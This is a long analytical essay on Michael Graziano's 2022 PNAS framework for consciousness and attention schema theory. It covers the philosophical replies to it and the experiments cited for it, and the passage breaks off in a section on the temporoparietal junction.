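# Michael Graziano's "A conceptual framework for consciousness" (PNAS, 2022)

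## The paper's argument from two principles

Michael Graziano's *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 29 April 2022, is a theoretical article about why people believe that they have conscious experience. Graziano, its only author, is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton University. He earlier studied how neurons in the monkey brain register the space around the body and how the motor cortex controls movement, and his laboratory has studied the brain basis of consciousness since about 2010. The nine-page article reports no new data. It contains a general argument, a specific theory built on that argument, a review of experiments and a speculative history of how consciousness evolved. The general argument fills roughly the first three pages, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the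 theory.

Graziano traces the approach to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how people report on their own mental processes, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's *The Bisected Brain* (1970), and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). All four writers treated what people say about their own minds as something the brain produces and may get wrong. Gazzaniga also edited Graziano's article for the journal.

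### Experience and the hard problem

In ordinary use, the word "consciousness" covers most of mental life. Graziano asks the reader to picture a bucket full of thoughts, decisions, memories, perceptions, emotions and self-knowledge. One can study any of these items, but his subject is the bucket, the fact that a person experiences any of them at all. A computerized monitoring system might register a red object and report that it is red, while a person looking at the same object says that she experiences redness. Graziano calls this additional property experience, or sometimes "experienceness". He means that it feels like something to see, think or remember, and that this feeling is distinct from the thing seen, thought or remembered. Another puzzle is why most of the information in a brain never gets into the bucket.

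This difficulty is usually called the hard problem, a phrase the philosopher David Chalmers made popular in the 1990s. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) states it as the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as explaining learning, memory or verbal report. These are easy in the sense that we know what would solve them, which is finding the mechanism that performs each function. Chalmers thinks that even after scientists have explained every such function, they can still ask why performing it comes with experience.

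Phenomenal realists, such as Chalmers, hold that experience exists and that a theory must explain it as well as why people believe in it. Illusionists, a label that comes from the philosopher Keith Frankish, hold that experience, as introspection presents it, does not exist, and that the task is to explain why it seems to. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Faced with an apparent case, one can revise physics to make room for it, look for some known force behind it, or work out how the trick is done. Illusionists take the third approach to experience.

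Frankish called illusionism a minority position, and two years later Chalmers wrote that only a small minority of theorists held it. Graziano suspects that the broader approach, which he prefers to call the "self-model approach", may no longer be a minority view among scientists. He cites nineteen works whose arguments at least partly overlap with it. One of them is the article by Chalmers, who says he is not an illusionist, so the list is a poor measure of how many people agree.

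Graziano calls most existing theories of consciousness "mystical", by which he means that they presuppose an essence that cannot be measured. Scientists can measure neurons and signals, but an experience, as people describe it, is something a person can only have and attest to. A theorist who assumes that such a thing exists and asks what in the brain produces it is therefore trying to explain something that cannot be measured. *Understanding consciousness* (Graziano, 2021) gives two examples. In global workspace theory, attention boosts some information until it reaches a central network in the brain, and the person then becomes conscious of it. In integrated information theory, consciousness arises when a system combines its information to a sufficient degree by a mathematical measure. Scientists can study the network or calculate the measure, but Graziano complains that in both theories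 the feeling then simply appears. He calls this a disguised dualism, a belief in a separate mental substance that has survived in theories about the brain. Many of the theorists he has in mind regard themselves as physicalists and would reject the description.

If experience adds nothing to what a brain can do, it is also hard to see how natural selection could have favored it.

### Principle 1: a belief needs information

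Graziano's argument starts from two principles about how brains handle information. The first is that "Information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain." Nobody can think, believe or claim anything unless information in the brain represents it. That information must also have a form and location that let it affect the systems that produce thought and speech. He compares the principle to a conservation law.

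Graziano's example is an apple. If a person believes and says that there is an apple in front of her, her brain must contain information about an apple, but there need not be a real one. Someone who is hallucinating can insist that he sees an apple, and the immediate cause of his insistence is the same as anyone else's, the information in his brain. A person could also sit in front of many apples and have no belief about them, if no information about them had entered her brain.

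Graziano then applies the same argument to experience as he did to the apple. People are certain that they have experiences, and they say so. By principle 1, their brains must therefore contain information that describes experience. If someone believes that she is consciously experiencing a color, her brain must contain information that she is experiencing it, as well as information about the color. The information about the color alone would support only the statement that the thing is red.

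It follows that having experience is different from believing that one has it. Graziano thinks almost every theorist of consciousness has conflated the two by tacitly assuming that people believe they have experience because they do have it. In his account, the information is sufficient for the belief, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. The information is also necessary, because a person with a great deal of experience but no information about it would not know what experience was and would never mention it.

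Most readers will want to object that they know they have a feeling, rather than merely believe it, because they can feel it right now. Graziano says this is the most common argument he has encountered in the field. He calls it a tautology because it uses the feeling as evidence for itself. He also explains why people find it so convincing. When a person asks herself whether she has a subjective feeling, her higher cognition draws on information that deeper brain systems have already put together automatically. That information constrains her to answer yes, however often she repeats the check.

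The charge of circularity removes one argument for the existence of the feeling, but it is not an argument against the feeling, and Graziano does not use it as one. He writes that he is not denying the existence of conscious experience with principle 1, and that whether an actual feeling accompanies the belief is a separate question he will return to.

The principle still puts Graziano at odds with a philosophical tradition. He associates it with Descartes, Kant and Schopenhauer, and it treats experience as primary and everything else as inferred from it. Anyone in that tradition would reject the comparison with the apple, because they hold that we infer the apple but not the experience. Graziano replies that the tradition has blocked progress, since by definition nobody can explain an irreducible starting point. He also argues that it has missed a step, because people's belief that they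 have experience derives from information, as every other belief does.

### Principle 2: the brain's models simplify

The second premise is that "the brain's models are never accurate". A model here is a set of information that the brain builds to represent something, in a form simplified for use. The premise is worded more strongly than the idea behind it, which Graziano explains using the phrase "never fully accurate". A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Graziano's non-mystical approach to consciousness* (2022), a blog post about the article, said he must mean this weaker claim, because someone who sees an apple where there is an apple has an accurate model of it. Graziano argues that a rough model has advantages because a brain can compute it quickly and with little energy.

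His first example is white light, which is physically a mixture of many wavelengths. The visual system represents it as a high value for brightness and low values in a small number of color channels, so white looks like light with the color removed. Newton reported the opposite in 1672, and children now learn this at school, but knowing it doesn't change how white looks to them. The low-level visual system builds its model automatically, and knowledge in higher areas of the cortex cannot alter it.

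We need to explain why the visual system represents white light as pure, not find a process that cleans the color out of the light. The same kind of explanation applies to phantom limbs. Some people who have lost an arm still feel one, invisible and attached to the body. Neurologists say that the brain keeps a model of the body and that the model still includes the arm, so they don't ask how an invisible arm can grow from a stump.

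The two examples are less alike than Graziano's treatment of them suggests. White light exists and the visual system misdescribes it, whereas the phantom arm does not exist, although the body to which the model assigns it does. In his view, experience resembles both cases. A real process underlies the belief, as a real body underlies the phantom, but the intangible property that people attribute to themselves does not exist, just as the missing arm does not.

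Graziano applies both principles to the hard problem. By principle 1, the brain contains information that depicts experience as intangible and beyond measurement. By principle 2, that information is not accurate. He concludes that scientists do not have to find or explain anything with exactly the properties it depicts.

### The five steps and process A

Graziano sets out the resulting framework in five steps.

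1. The brain contains some physical process that scientists could objectively measure. He leaves it unidentified at first and calls it "process A".
2. The brain builds a model of process A, in order to monitor and represent it.
3. The model is a simplification, without the fine physical detail.
4. Information from this imperfect model reaches higher cognition, and as a result people believe, think and claim that they have an intangible experience.
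5. Philosophers and scientists try, mistakenly, to discover what combination of physical ingredients makes the intangible experience emerge.

In the theory Graziano then proposes, process A is selective attention, in which the brain strengthens some signals and suppresses competing ones. The model of process A is an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention that a system builds and uses to predict and control that attention.

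Suppose a person looks at an apple and says, "I experience redness." The apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which sets off signals in her eyes and visual cortex. All of this is physical. Her visual system uses these signals to build a model of something round and red. The redness is part of what the model depicts, and it stands in for the spectrum, just as whiteness stands in for a mixture of wavelengths. If nothing else happened, she could say that the apple is red, as the monitoring system could, but she would have no reason to mention experience.

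She is also attending to the apple, so signals about it grow stronger than signals about the table or the noise in the street, and they have more influence on what she remembers and decides. This attention is process A. It is physical too, and neuroscientists routinely measure it. Her brain builds a model of it, which depicts, roughly, something inside her that has taken vivid possession of the apple. The model contains nothing about neurons, synapses or competition between signals. It is physical, since it consists of information in her brain, and only the ghostly possession it depicts is not. Graziano supposes that the brain binds this element of experience to the roundness and redness, almost as if being experienced were one more feature of the apple. The brain does all this automatically, and the model changes from moment to moment. If she stops attending to the apple, the element of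 experience drops out and the roundness and redness lose strength, but her brain rebuilds the model when she attends to it again.

Her higher cognition has access to the combined model, which leads her to believe that, besides a red apple, there is an experience of its redness. Her speech system puts this belief into words. The belief and the utterance are physical events, and the intangible experience appears in this account only as something she claims to have. Graziano explains what she said without adding a feeling as an extra cause. Suppose a philosopher hears her, finds that the same is true of himself, and asks how the visual cortex gives rise to felt redness. He has arrived at the fifth step, and is looking for the intangible experience that the model describes when he should be looking for what the brain was actually modeling.

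Graziano calls this the "2+2 approach" because, he says, it has no wiggle room. He maintains that his framework must be correct if the two principles are true, whereas other theorists propose that some arrangement of neurons might generate the feeling of consciousness, and may be right or wrong. The two principles are modest premises for such a strong claim. A model that is never fully accurate could still be right on some particular point, and critics have asked why it couldn't be right that there is a feeling.

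The deduction is meant to establish only the framework. Graziano leaves the remaining questions to a specific theory, which evidence could support or overturn. These questions are what process A is, which brain systems carry it out and which ones model it, what an animal gains from the process or the model, and which species have them. If attention turned out to be the wrong candidate for process A, some other process could take its place in the first step.

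### Caricature, illusion and the feeling itself

The framework is plainly a form of what Frankish named illusionism, but Graziano is reluctant to call himself an illusionist because the word suggests to most people that there is nothing there, or, as he put it in *Understanding consciousness*, that "nobody is home". He prefers "caricature", and still did in *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024). A caricature depicts something real but exaggerates or leaves out some of its features, which can make it useful.

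He makes the same point with a police sketch of a suspect. Someone who used the sketch to look for a flat man made of graphite would fail, because flatness and graphite are properties of the drawing. In Graziano's view, theorists who look for an intangible essence in the brain are making this mistake. But it would be equally wrong to dismiss the sketch as an empty illusion, since the suspect exists and the sketch is a guide to him. It makes more sense to ask what real thing the sketch represents, how it came to differ from that thing, and what purpose it serves.

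It is doubtful that this separates Graziano much from the illusionists. Frankish distinguishes a weak and a strong form of illusionism. Weak illusionists think that experiences have a felt quality but that introspection misrepresents some of its features, for instance by presenting it as private or impossible to describe. Strong illusionists deny the felt quality altogether. Both accept that introspection responds to real physical properties of the brain and misrepresents them, and the word "caricature" commits Graziano to no more than that. His position depends on his answer to the question he put off, whether a feeling accompanies the belief.

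On the last page of text, Graziano lists things that an attention schema cannot explain. These include creativity and most mental processes, such as making decisions, having emotions and remembering the past. At most, the schema explains why people sometimes believe that an experience accompanied a decision or a memory. It also cannot explain how a feeling itself emerges from the brain. Graziano lists "phenomenal experience" alongside the soul, chi and the ghost in the machine, and writes that the theory accounts for people's belief in such things but "does not posit that we actually have intangible essences or feelings inside us".

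Graziano declines to posit a feeling, which is weaker than denying that there is one, but his reason for declining leans toward denial. He argues that taking the feeling as given assumes that one of the brain's models is literally accurate, which principle 2 rules out. This puts him much nearer to the strong form of illusionism than his dislike of the word would suggest. It also puts him at odds with Chalmers, who takes seriously the prospect of a mechanistic explanation of everything people say about consciousness but holds that the hard problem would remain.

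## How philosophers and scientists answered the argument

Graziano's critics have mostly left his two principles alone. They dispute whether the principles explain experience, or only people's belief that they have it.

### The commentary of March 2022

Graziano had made the same argument a few weeks before the PNAS article appeared, in a commentary published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in March 2022. It was one of several responding to a critique of integrated information theory by Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf. Graziano agreed with the critique and complained that the field had ignored an explanation of consciousness available for decades. He set out the two principles in nearly the words he used in PNAS, but drew a stronger conclusion. In PNAS he put off the question of whether a feeling accompanies the belief in one, while in the commentary he wrote that information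 about feeling "fully explains the phenomenon". He argued that positing an actual feeling as well explains nothing, because it does not account for why people believe, think and claim that they have one.

Graziano argued that integrated information theory violates both principles. In his view, its proponents try to explain a feeling when they should explain how the brain comes to contain information about a feeling. They also start from features that people find in their experience through introspection, such as unity and richness, and look for something measurable with the same features. Graziano thinks this confuses features of the brain's description with features of the thing it describes.

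A police sketch is useful, though, because it resembles the suspect. Graziano can hardly disagree, since he writes in PNAS that the brain's models reflect general properties of the things they represent. A sketch gets the color of a face wrong but the shape of the nose roughly right. To dismiss the feeling, Graziano must show that it is something the brain's model gets wrong, like the color, and principle 2 gives no way to tell which features those are.

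Graziano also relies on introspection himself. He can partly defend this, because he can treat people's reports as evidence about the model in their brains without assuming that the reports are true. But he picks attention as the thing modeled in part because it resembles experience as people describe it, a capacity to take vivid possession of things, and to that extent he trusts their description.

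Integrated information theory also probably violates neither principle. A proponent can agree that people need information about their experience to talk about it, and that this information is simplified, but still hold that it is correct about unity and richness. The proponent must still explain how integrated information leads people to say that they are conscious. Chalmers thinks every realist theory must explain this, and that integrated information theory has trouble doing so. According to the theory, a computer simulation of a highly integrated system could have no integrated information, yet it would produce the same reports. The integration therefore seems to play no essential part in producing them. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it does not contradict principle 1.

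### Who the opponents are

Tony Cheng, a philosopher in Taipei, answered the PNAS article in a short letter, *Demystifying Consciousness and Non-cognitive Theories of Consciousness* (2022). He accepts the two principles for the sake of discussion but objects to how Graziano describes the other side. Graziano introduces the hard problem by stating that "Experience is nonphysical". Cheng replies that if the problem rested on that statement, anyone who rejects nonphysical things could dismiss it. He thinks the problem arises because experience seems to resist functional analysis, which explains a state by what it does. Someone can find this puzzling and still think that experience is physical.

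Chalmers, too, writes that the problem requires only "the basic fact that there is something it is like to be us." This matters because Graziano's argument works best against belief in an intangible essence, which many phenomenal realists don't hold.

Cheng thinks the real disagreement is between cognitive and non-cognitive theories. Cognitive theorists, a label he takes from Dennett, explain consciousness by what the brain does with information, such as making it available for thought and speech. Non-cognitive theorists think experience can include more than the brain uses in these ways. Cheng's example is the philosopher Ned Block, who argues that people experience more than they attend to. Block's claim conflicts with the attention schema theory, but it isn't mystical in the usual sense. Graziano calls any theory mystical if it takes the feeling for granted, which may well include Block's.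 But calling a theory mystical in that broad sense gives no reason to think it false. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup had made a related complaint in *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness* (IAI News, 2020), that Graziano sorts everyone into materialists and mystics.

### What follows from the two principles

The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns wrote sympathetically about the article three days after it came out. The blogger values Graziano's general approach more than his attention schema theory, and concludes from it that introspection is unreliable, so scientists should investigate why people find what they do when they introspect. Some of the blog's readers were less impressed. One had expected Graziano to explain how and why a physical brain generates subjective experience, and thought he had explained only why experience seems mysterious, which this reader considered a much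 smaller achievement.

Whether the reader is right depends on how far the two principles reach. The argument, written out in full, runs as follows.

1. People believe that they have an intangible experience.
2. Nobody can believe anything unless information in the brain represents it (principle 1).
3. So the brain contains a model that depicts an intangible experience.
4. The brain's models are never fully accurate (principle 2).
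5. So the model of experience is not fully accurate.
6. So there is no experience for science to explain, only the belief in it.

Statement 3 follows from 1 and 2, and statement 5 follows from 3 and 4, but 6 does not follow from 5. People take experience to be intangible, private, unified and rich, and to feel like something. A model that depicts all of these properties is inaccurate if it is wrong about any one of them. Principle 2 therefore gives us good reason to think that people misdescribe their experience in some respect. To reach 6, Graziano needs a further premise, that the feeling itself is one of the things the model gets wrong. An inaccurate model can still depict something real, as the visual system's model of an apple does when it simplifies the apple's color.

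Graziano's own conclusion is more careful than statement 6. He concludes only that science need not explain something with exactly the properties depicted. That follows, but a realist is asking him to explain only one of those properties.

Another of the blog's readers objected that "never accurate" should be "never fully accurate". If the brain's models were never accurate about anything, statement 6 would follow, but so would the conclusion that there are no apples. Adding "fully" makes the principle plausible, but statement 6 no longer follows from it. The blogger suggested a more charitable reading, that Graziano means the models are accurate enough for the tasks they evolved to serve, but not as a guide to how the mind is built. This premise is better, but it implies only that we shouldn't rely on introspection to learn what experience is, not that introspection is wrong about the feeling.

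The principle as stated doesn't quite establish even the modest claim that people misdescribe their experience, because a model can also fall short by leaving things out. A street map without footpaths is incomplete, but it may contain no errors. In Graziano's account, the model omits the physical details of process A, and people come to believe that they have something nonphysical. In an early draft of his paper on the meta-problem, the problem of why people think consciousness is hard to explain, Chalmers lists this among several proposals that rely on a step from omitting physical details to believing in something nonphysical, and he doubts that the step is automatic. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Armstrong, a stage trick in which a sheet covers a woman's head and the audience sees a headless woman. But we don't usually see people as headless when something hides their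 heads. Someone can also have no idea how a computer physically carries out its processes and still not think that those processes are nonphysical.

Chalmers adds that having a model of oneself is not enough either. People represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and hardly anyone finds these deeply mysterious. So something particular to the model of experience must produce the puzzlement. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) offers the attention schema as a direct answer to the meta-problem. His proposal that the schema depicts a vivid inner possession of things is at least the right kind of answer, since it concerns what the model contains. But it is a hypothesis about the brain that the two principles don't establish.

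They also don't establish that there is any process A. In his 2024 article, Graziano considers a "hard illusionism" in which the model of experience represents nothing at all. He finds this unlikely because evolution would hardly have shaped the brain to spend energy modeling things that don't exist, and because almost all people, in every culture, seem to have a similar model. These reasons are sensible but empirical, so the framework leaves more open than the name "2+2" suggests.

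### Is the feeling one of the errors?

Chalmers thinks that Graziano can't avoid the hard problem by calling experience a caricature. He classes Graziano as a weak illusionist, because Graziano rejected the strong form in a 2016 article, and argues that weak illusionism leaves the hard problem unsolved. If people do have experiences and are mistaken only in thinking them nonphysical, we still don't know why some physical processes feel like anything. An illusionist who wants to dissolve the problem has to deny that any of them do feel like anything. Chalmers adds that a theorist who defines experience as whatever causes people to report it can say that experience exists, but has still denied that it exists in the ordinary sense of the word.

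Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. He does not claim, as some philosophers do, that the view contradicts itself because an illusion is already an experience. An illusion can simply be a false judgment. For example, people tend to judge that they see in full detail across their whole visual field, and they can be wrong about this without having a special experience of detail. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, goes further and argues that strong illusionism can be rejected a priori, without appeal to empirical evidence.

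Graziano would call the argument from pain circular, as he does the claim to know a feeling by feeling it. Chalmers can answer that his evidence is that people feel pain, which he considers more certain than any philosophical premise that anyone could use against it. He doesn't offer the obviousness of pain as evidence, because he agrees that illusionists can predict that he will find it obvious. François Kammerer, an illusionist, argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that the premise about pain lacks the kind of support that the argument needs. Chalmers admits that illusionists have the more interesting side of the debate and that neither side has a satisfactory reply to the charge of absurdity, but he still favors realism. Most theorists apparently do too, since Kammerer still describes illusionism as very much a minority view.

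Frankish calls the view he defends illusionism. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), he defines phenomenal realism as the belief that experiences have irreducibly subjective properties. These exist only for the person having the experience, and no account of what the experience does can capture them. He objects that theorists who accept such properties can neither explain them nor find out where they occur. Some confine them to humans, while others extend them to fundamental particles or the whole universe. No experiment could decide between these theories, because scientists can only correlate brain states with what people do and say. Frankish thinks it more reasonable to suppose that no such properties exist, and that the brain's monitoring of its own states inclines people to believe in them. He calls this an illusion because the inclination persists even in people who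 have rejected the belief.

The philosopher Galen Strawson has written that if illusionist views were true, there would be no suffering, and nobody would ever have hurt anyone. Frankish replies that illusionists reject a theory of what pain is, not pain itself, much as biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force were not claiming that everyone was dead. He describes pain as an enormously complex set of bodily, psychological and behavioral reactions to harm. Strawson answers that this changes the meaning of the word. Kastrup made the same charge against Graziano, who had written that "consciousness doesn't happen" and later denied having said that it does not exist.

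Frankish and Chalmers could both accept Graziano's two principles and still disagree about whether there is more to feeling pain than the reactions. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that any explanation of what people say about consciousness could settle the matter. He argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can supply such an explanation, and that we cannot choose between these explanations without assuming one of the positions.

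### If experience is process A

One kind of realist can accept the argument through statement 5 and still hold that experience is real. Chalmers sets out this position without endorsing it. On this view, experience is whatever our introspective models represent. Those models represent attention or a similar process, so experience is that process. People do have experiences, but they are wrong to think them intangible.

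Graziano's favorite example, white light, supports this reply. Newton showed that white light is a mixture of colors, not that it doesn't exist. The phantom limb is a better example for Graziano because the brain's model represents a limb that is missing, but he would need to show that experience is more like a phantom limb than like white light.

Graziano rejects the identification of experience with attention. He writes that integrated information, a candidate for process A, would have no relationship to consciousness at all without a model of it, and the same reasoning applies to attention. A realist who accepts the identification would say that an animal with attention but no model of attention has experiences and doesn't know it, while Graziano would say that nothing in the animal corresponds to what people call experience.

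This response leaves the realist with two equally awkward objections. Chalmers would still ask why attention should feel like anything. Frankish asks how, if experience is irreducibly subjective, it can be a physical process, which anyone with the right instruments can study, and, if it isn't, how this kind of realism differs from illusionism.

### Arrow B

Graziano's best answer to the realists does not depend on principle 2. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, he distinguishes two gaps in the usual account of consciousness. Most theorists try to close the first, Arrow A, which leads from neurons to a feeling. Arrow B leads from the feeling back to neurons. When a man says that he has an experience of an apple, activity in his speech network moves his muscles, and that activity depends on information elsewhere in his brain. If the feeling causes him to say this, it must have excited some neurons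 and inhibited others in exactly the pattern that encodes its presence.

The retina has rods and cones that turn light into neural signals. Graziano argues that the brain would need something comparable for feelings, and nobody has found it. Neurons would have to respond to the feeling itself, not just to the electric fields, oscillations or whatever else supposedly gives rise to it.

Graziano argues that having something in one's head is not enough to know about it or report it. This is his answer to people who are tempted to reply that Bob says he has an experience because he has one. The brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, for example, but nobody can introspect it because, as far as anyone knows, the brain does not encode that pattern in a form available to thought. Without Arrow B, a person might have a magnificent experience, but it would not be why she believed in it, and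 its properties would not affect how she described it.

The argument could undermine the main evidence for feeling, which is people's own testimony, but it does not prove that there is no feeling. How much it weakens a realist's position depends on the kind of realism they hold.

The argument does the most damage to realists who think that experience accompanies brain processes without affecting them. In their view, people would say the same things about their experiences even if they had none, or if they felt pleasure whenever they now feel pain. It therefore looks like luck that what people say is true. Chalmers acknowledges the problem, and Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, develops his own version and considers illusionism as one response. Chalmers suggests that beliefs about experience are partly made up of the experiences themselves, and that people are directly acquainted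 with their experiences, so the beliefs can be justified whatever caused them. These replies may show that the beliefs are justified, but they don't explain why people say true things about their experiences, and Chalmers concedes that an uncomfortable coincidence remains.

Dualists who think that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain already believe in Arrow B. Graziano can fairly ask them where and how the mind does this.

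Chalmers prefers a different option, in which experience itself carries out the causal processes that scientists describe in other terms. We can explain a person's behavior as a computation without mentioning the neurons that carry it out. Experience might similarly carry out the processes that neuroscientists describe. The brain would then need no special receptors for experience, because experience would already be part of what causes behavior. Chalmers admits that nobody has worked out how experience could play this role, and that it may still seem lucky that experience plays it rather than something else.

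The argument does not work against a realist who says that experience is process A. If experience is attention, then neurons that register attention register experience, and Graziano's own theory requires the brain to have a way of registering attention. He can separate experience from what the neurons register only by stipulating that the feeling is something more than the physical process, which this realist denies.

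Graziano also replies that even if Arrow B exists, people would still know their experience only through a simplified model of it. The experience itself might differ from what anyone describes as much as New York City differs from a paper map, so he concludes that even the traditional account becomes an illusionist one. A realist who identifies experience with attention can agree with nearly all of this and still hold that experience exists and that the model gets much of it right.

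## Whether attention is what the brain is modelling

In attention schema theory, process A is selective attention, and the model of it is the attention schema. Graziano originally proposed such a schema to explain how people and other primates control their attention so skillfully, not to explain consciousness. He took the idea from research on how the brain controls the body.

### From the body schema to the attention schema

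The body schema is the brain's model of the body. It represents the body's shape and position, tracks movement and predicts what a movement will do. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) give the example of women who wore feathered hats and avoided knocking the feathers, because their body schemas had come to include the hats. They also explain that the model loses precision when someone's arm is numb and hidden from view. The person can still move the arm, but has trouble holding it in place and may overshoot.

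Graziano lists three uses of the body schema. A person needs it to move well, uses it to understand how someone else's body is positioned, and can report some of its contents. With her eyes closed, for instance, she can say that her arm is raised. Graziano proposes that an attention schema has the same three uses. It lets a person control her own attention, work out what other people are attending to, and make claims about herself, including that she has experience.

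The schema would have to describe the current state of attention and predict how that state will change and what it will affect. In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) specifies that it would cover whether something caught the person's attention or she directed it, how widely it is spread, how intense it is, how much of it is going to a distraction, and how it is likely to affect her memory and decisions. The schema would leave out neurons and the competition between signals, since she can control her attention without knowing about them.

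The schema contains no information about the apple a person is looking at, so it is not a place in the brain where information becomes conscious. Graziano and Webb describe a larger representation that joins a model of the self, a model of the apple and a model of the attention that connects them. If a noise draws the person's attention away, this larger representation lapses until she attends to the apple again. She may still have some information about the apple, but none that would lead her to say she is experiencing it. A memory or an emotion can take the apple's place in the representation, because people can attend to those too. This is an advantage of the theory, since people report experiencing their thoughts as well as the things around them.

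Several commentators, including Frankish, asked why the brain would model only attention and not the mind as a whole. Graziano answers that hearing a bird, feeling happy and thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 have nothing in common except that the person is aware of them. When someone says she is aware of a bird, her attention schema accounts only for the claim of awareness, while the information about herself and the bird comes from other models. This is also why he doesn't expect the schema to explain decisions, emotions, memory or creativity.

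For the theory to be right, the brain must have a model of attention, higher cognition must have access to it, and its contents must be what people describe as experience. Graziano's main argument for the model comes from control engineering, in which a controller works better with a model of what it controls. Since people control attention well, he concludes that they must have an attention schema, and he cites artificial neural networks that controlled attention only when they had one. But a controller that works better with a model may still work without one. Graziano and Webb mention that one could learn to reach for things by trial and error, without a model. A brain could also have a model that its owner cannot report. For example, people adapt to a gentle force on the arm without noticing it. So the theory also needs evidence that connects the control of attention with what people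 say they experience.

### Attention to things people do not see

Attention and reported experience usually go together. In a well-known demonstration, many people counting the passes in a basketball video fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. But a faint or very brief stimulus can draw people's attention, as their reaction times show, even though they say they saw nothing. Graziano argues that we should expect this of a model, which usually tracks its object but sometimes misses it.

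If the schema misses some of a person's attention, she should be unable to report what she is attending to and also be worse at controlling that attention. Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues tested this prediction in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (2020). In their first four experiments, a ring flashed at one of ten places on a screen. Half a second later, a tilted line appeared either in the same place or just to one side, and participants pressed a key to report its tilt. For each participant, the line appeared on one side of the ring in 70 percent of trials. Anyone who learned this rule, consciously or not, could shift attention to that side and respond faster when the line appeared there. The researchers used this speed advantage to measure control of attention.

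| Experiment | People analyzed | Saw the ring | Knew the rule | Advantage on the likely side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 8.9 ms |
| 2 | 25 | Yes | No | 10.4 ms |
| 3 | 27 | No | No | 3.8 ms (not significant) |
| 4 | 36 | No | No | 10.7 ms, in the last 100 of 600 trials |

In the third experiment the ring was black instead of red, and the black rings that followed hid it so well that participants did not know it was there. It still drew their attention, but they no longer shifted reliably to the likely side. In the second experiment, participants saw the ring but never noticed the rule, so they had no deliberate strategy, yet they still shifted their attention to the likely side. The result of the third experiment therefore can't be explained simply by people being unable to deliberately use a cue they haven't seen.

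Graziano overstates such findings when he writes in PNAS that without consciousness of an item, control "almost entirely breaks down". In the fourth experiment the shift appeared after 500 trials, and it was as large as when people could see the ring. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that a slower kind of learning, which does not use a model, may have produced it. The contrast between the second and third experiments is also uncertain. The two advantages differ by 6.7 milliseconds, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 5.2 milliseconds, so it could easily be chance. Participants may also have learned less from the black ring because it was less conspicuous than the red one and drew only about half as much attention to itself.

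An earlier study avoids some of these problems. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, used the same white spot throughout and hid it with a 50-millisecond change in the timing of a ring that followed it. In one experiment, with 75 people, the spot was irrelevant to the task. When people could see the spot, they attended to it briefly and then, about half a second after it appeared, avoided its location, an effect called inhibition of return. When the spot was hidden, attention to it faded but the avoidance did not appear. The spot drew about as much attention overall in both conditions, so it's hard to argue that the hidden spot was just a weaker signal. Inhibition of return is also usually automatic, so a conscious decision to ignore the spot is an unlikely explanation.

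Researchers outside Graziano's laboratory had already reported that a distraction can disrupt people more when they are unaware of it. Together, these findings make a fairly good case that awareness helps people control attention, but they don't show that awareness depends on a model of attention. A supporter of global workspace theory could explain the findings by saying that information about a visible spot reaches many systems in the brain, including those that direct attention. Wilterson and colleagues reply that the simple form of that theory treats awareness as the highest level of attention, which implies that an unseen stimulus should never draw more attention than a seen one. They point out that it sometimes does, but accept that a more elaborate version of the theory could fit the data.

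### Beams from other people's eyes

The theory also predicts that people build models of other people's attention, and by principle 2 those models should be simplified. Many cultures have held that the eyes send something out. In *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2019) tested whether people unconsciously treat a gaze as a physical force. Online participants saw a paper tube standing on a table and a man's face in profile, looking at the tube. They adjusted a line to show how far the tube could tilt before it fell. If a gaze pushed on the tube, it would hold up a tube leaning toward the face and help topple one leaning away.

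The 147 people in the analysis let the tube lean 0.64 degrees further toward the face than away from it. When the man wore a blindfold, the difference was 0.15 degrees, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers calculated that the imaginary push would be about a hundredth of a newton, similar to a barely detectable breeze. None of the participants guessed what the experiment was about, and the effect remained after the researchers excluded the few who said vision involves something leaving the eyes.

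In later work, Guterstam and Graziano found that seeing someone gaze at an object produces activity in a brain area that processes motion. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, skeptical researchers offered a simpler explanation, that participants might be imagining the person reaching for the object. Guterstam and Graziano then added a motion signal, too weak to notice, that ran from pictured faces to an object. It changed participants' judgments of which face was paying more attention. This shows that motion can influence such judgments, but not that the brain normally produces motion signals to make them.

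Graziano values the eye beams as a clear example of a useful model that depicts something that doesn't exist. They are good evidence that people represent other people's attention inaccurately. But they are only indirect evidence about consciousness, because someone could model another person's gaze as a beam without modelling her own attention at all.

### The temporoparietal junction

Graziano suspects that the same brain network models a person's own attention and other people's. The best evidence concerns the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The TPJ becomes more active when people work out what someone else is attending to, and parts of it are also active in tasks that involve a person's own attention. If this network also builds the model on which people base their reports of experience, its activity should change with awareness even when attention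 stays the same.

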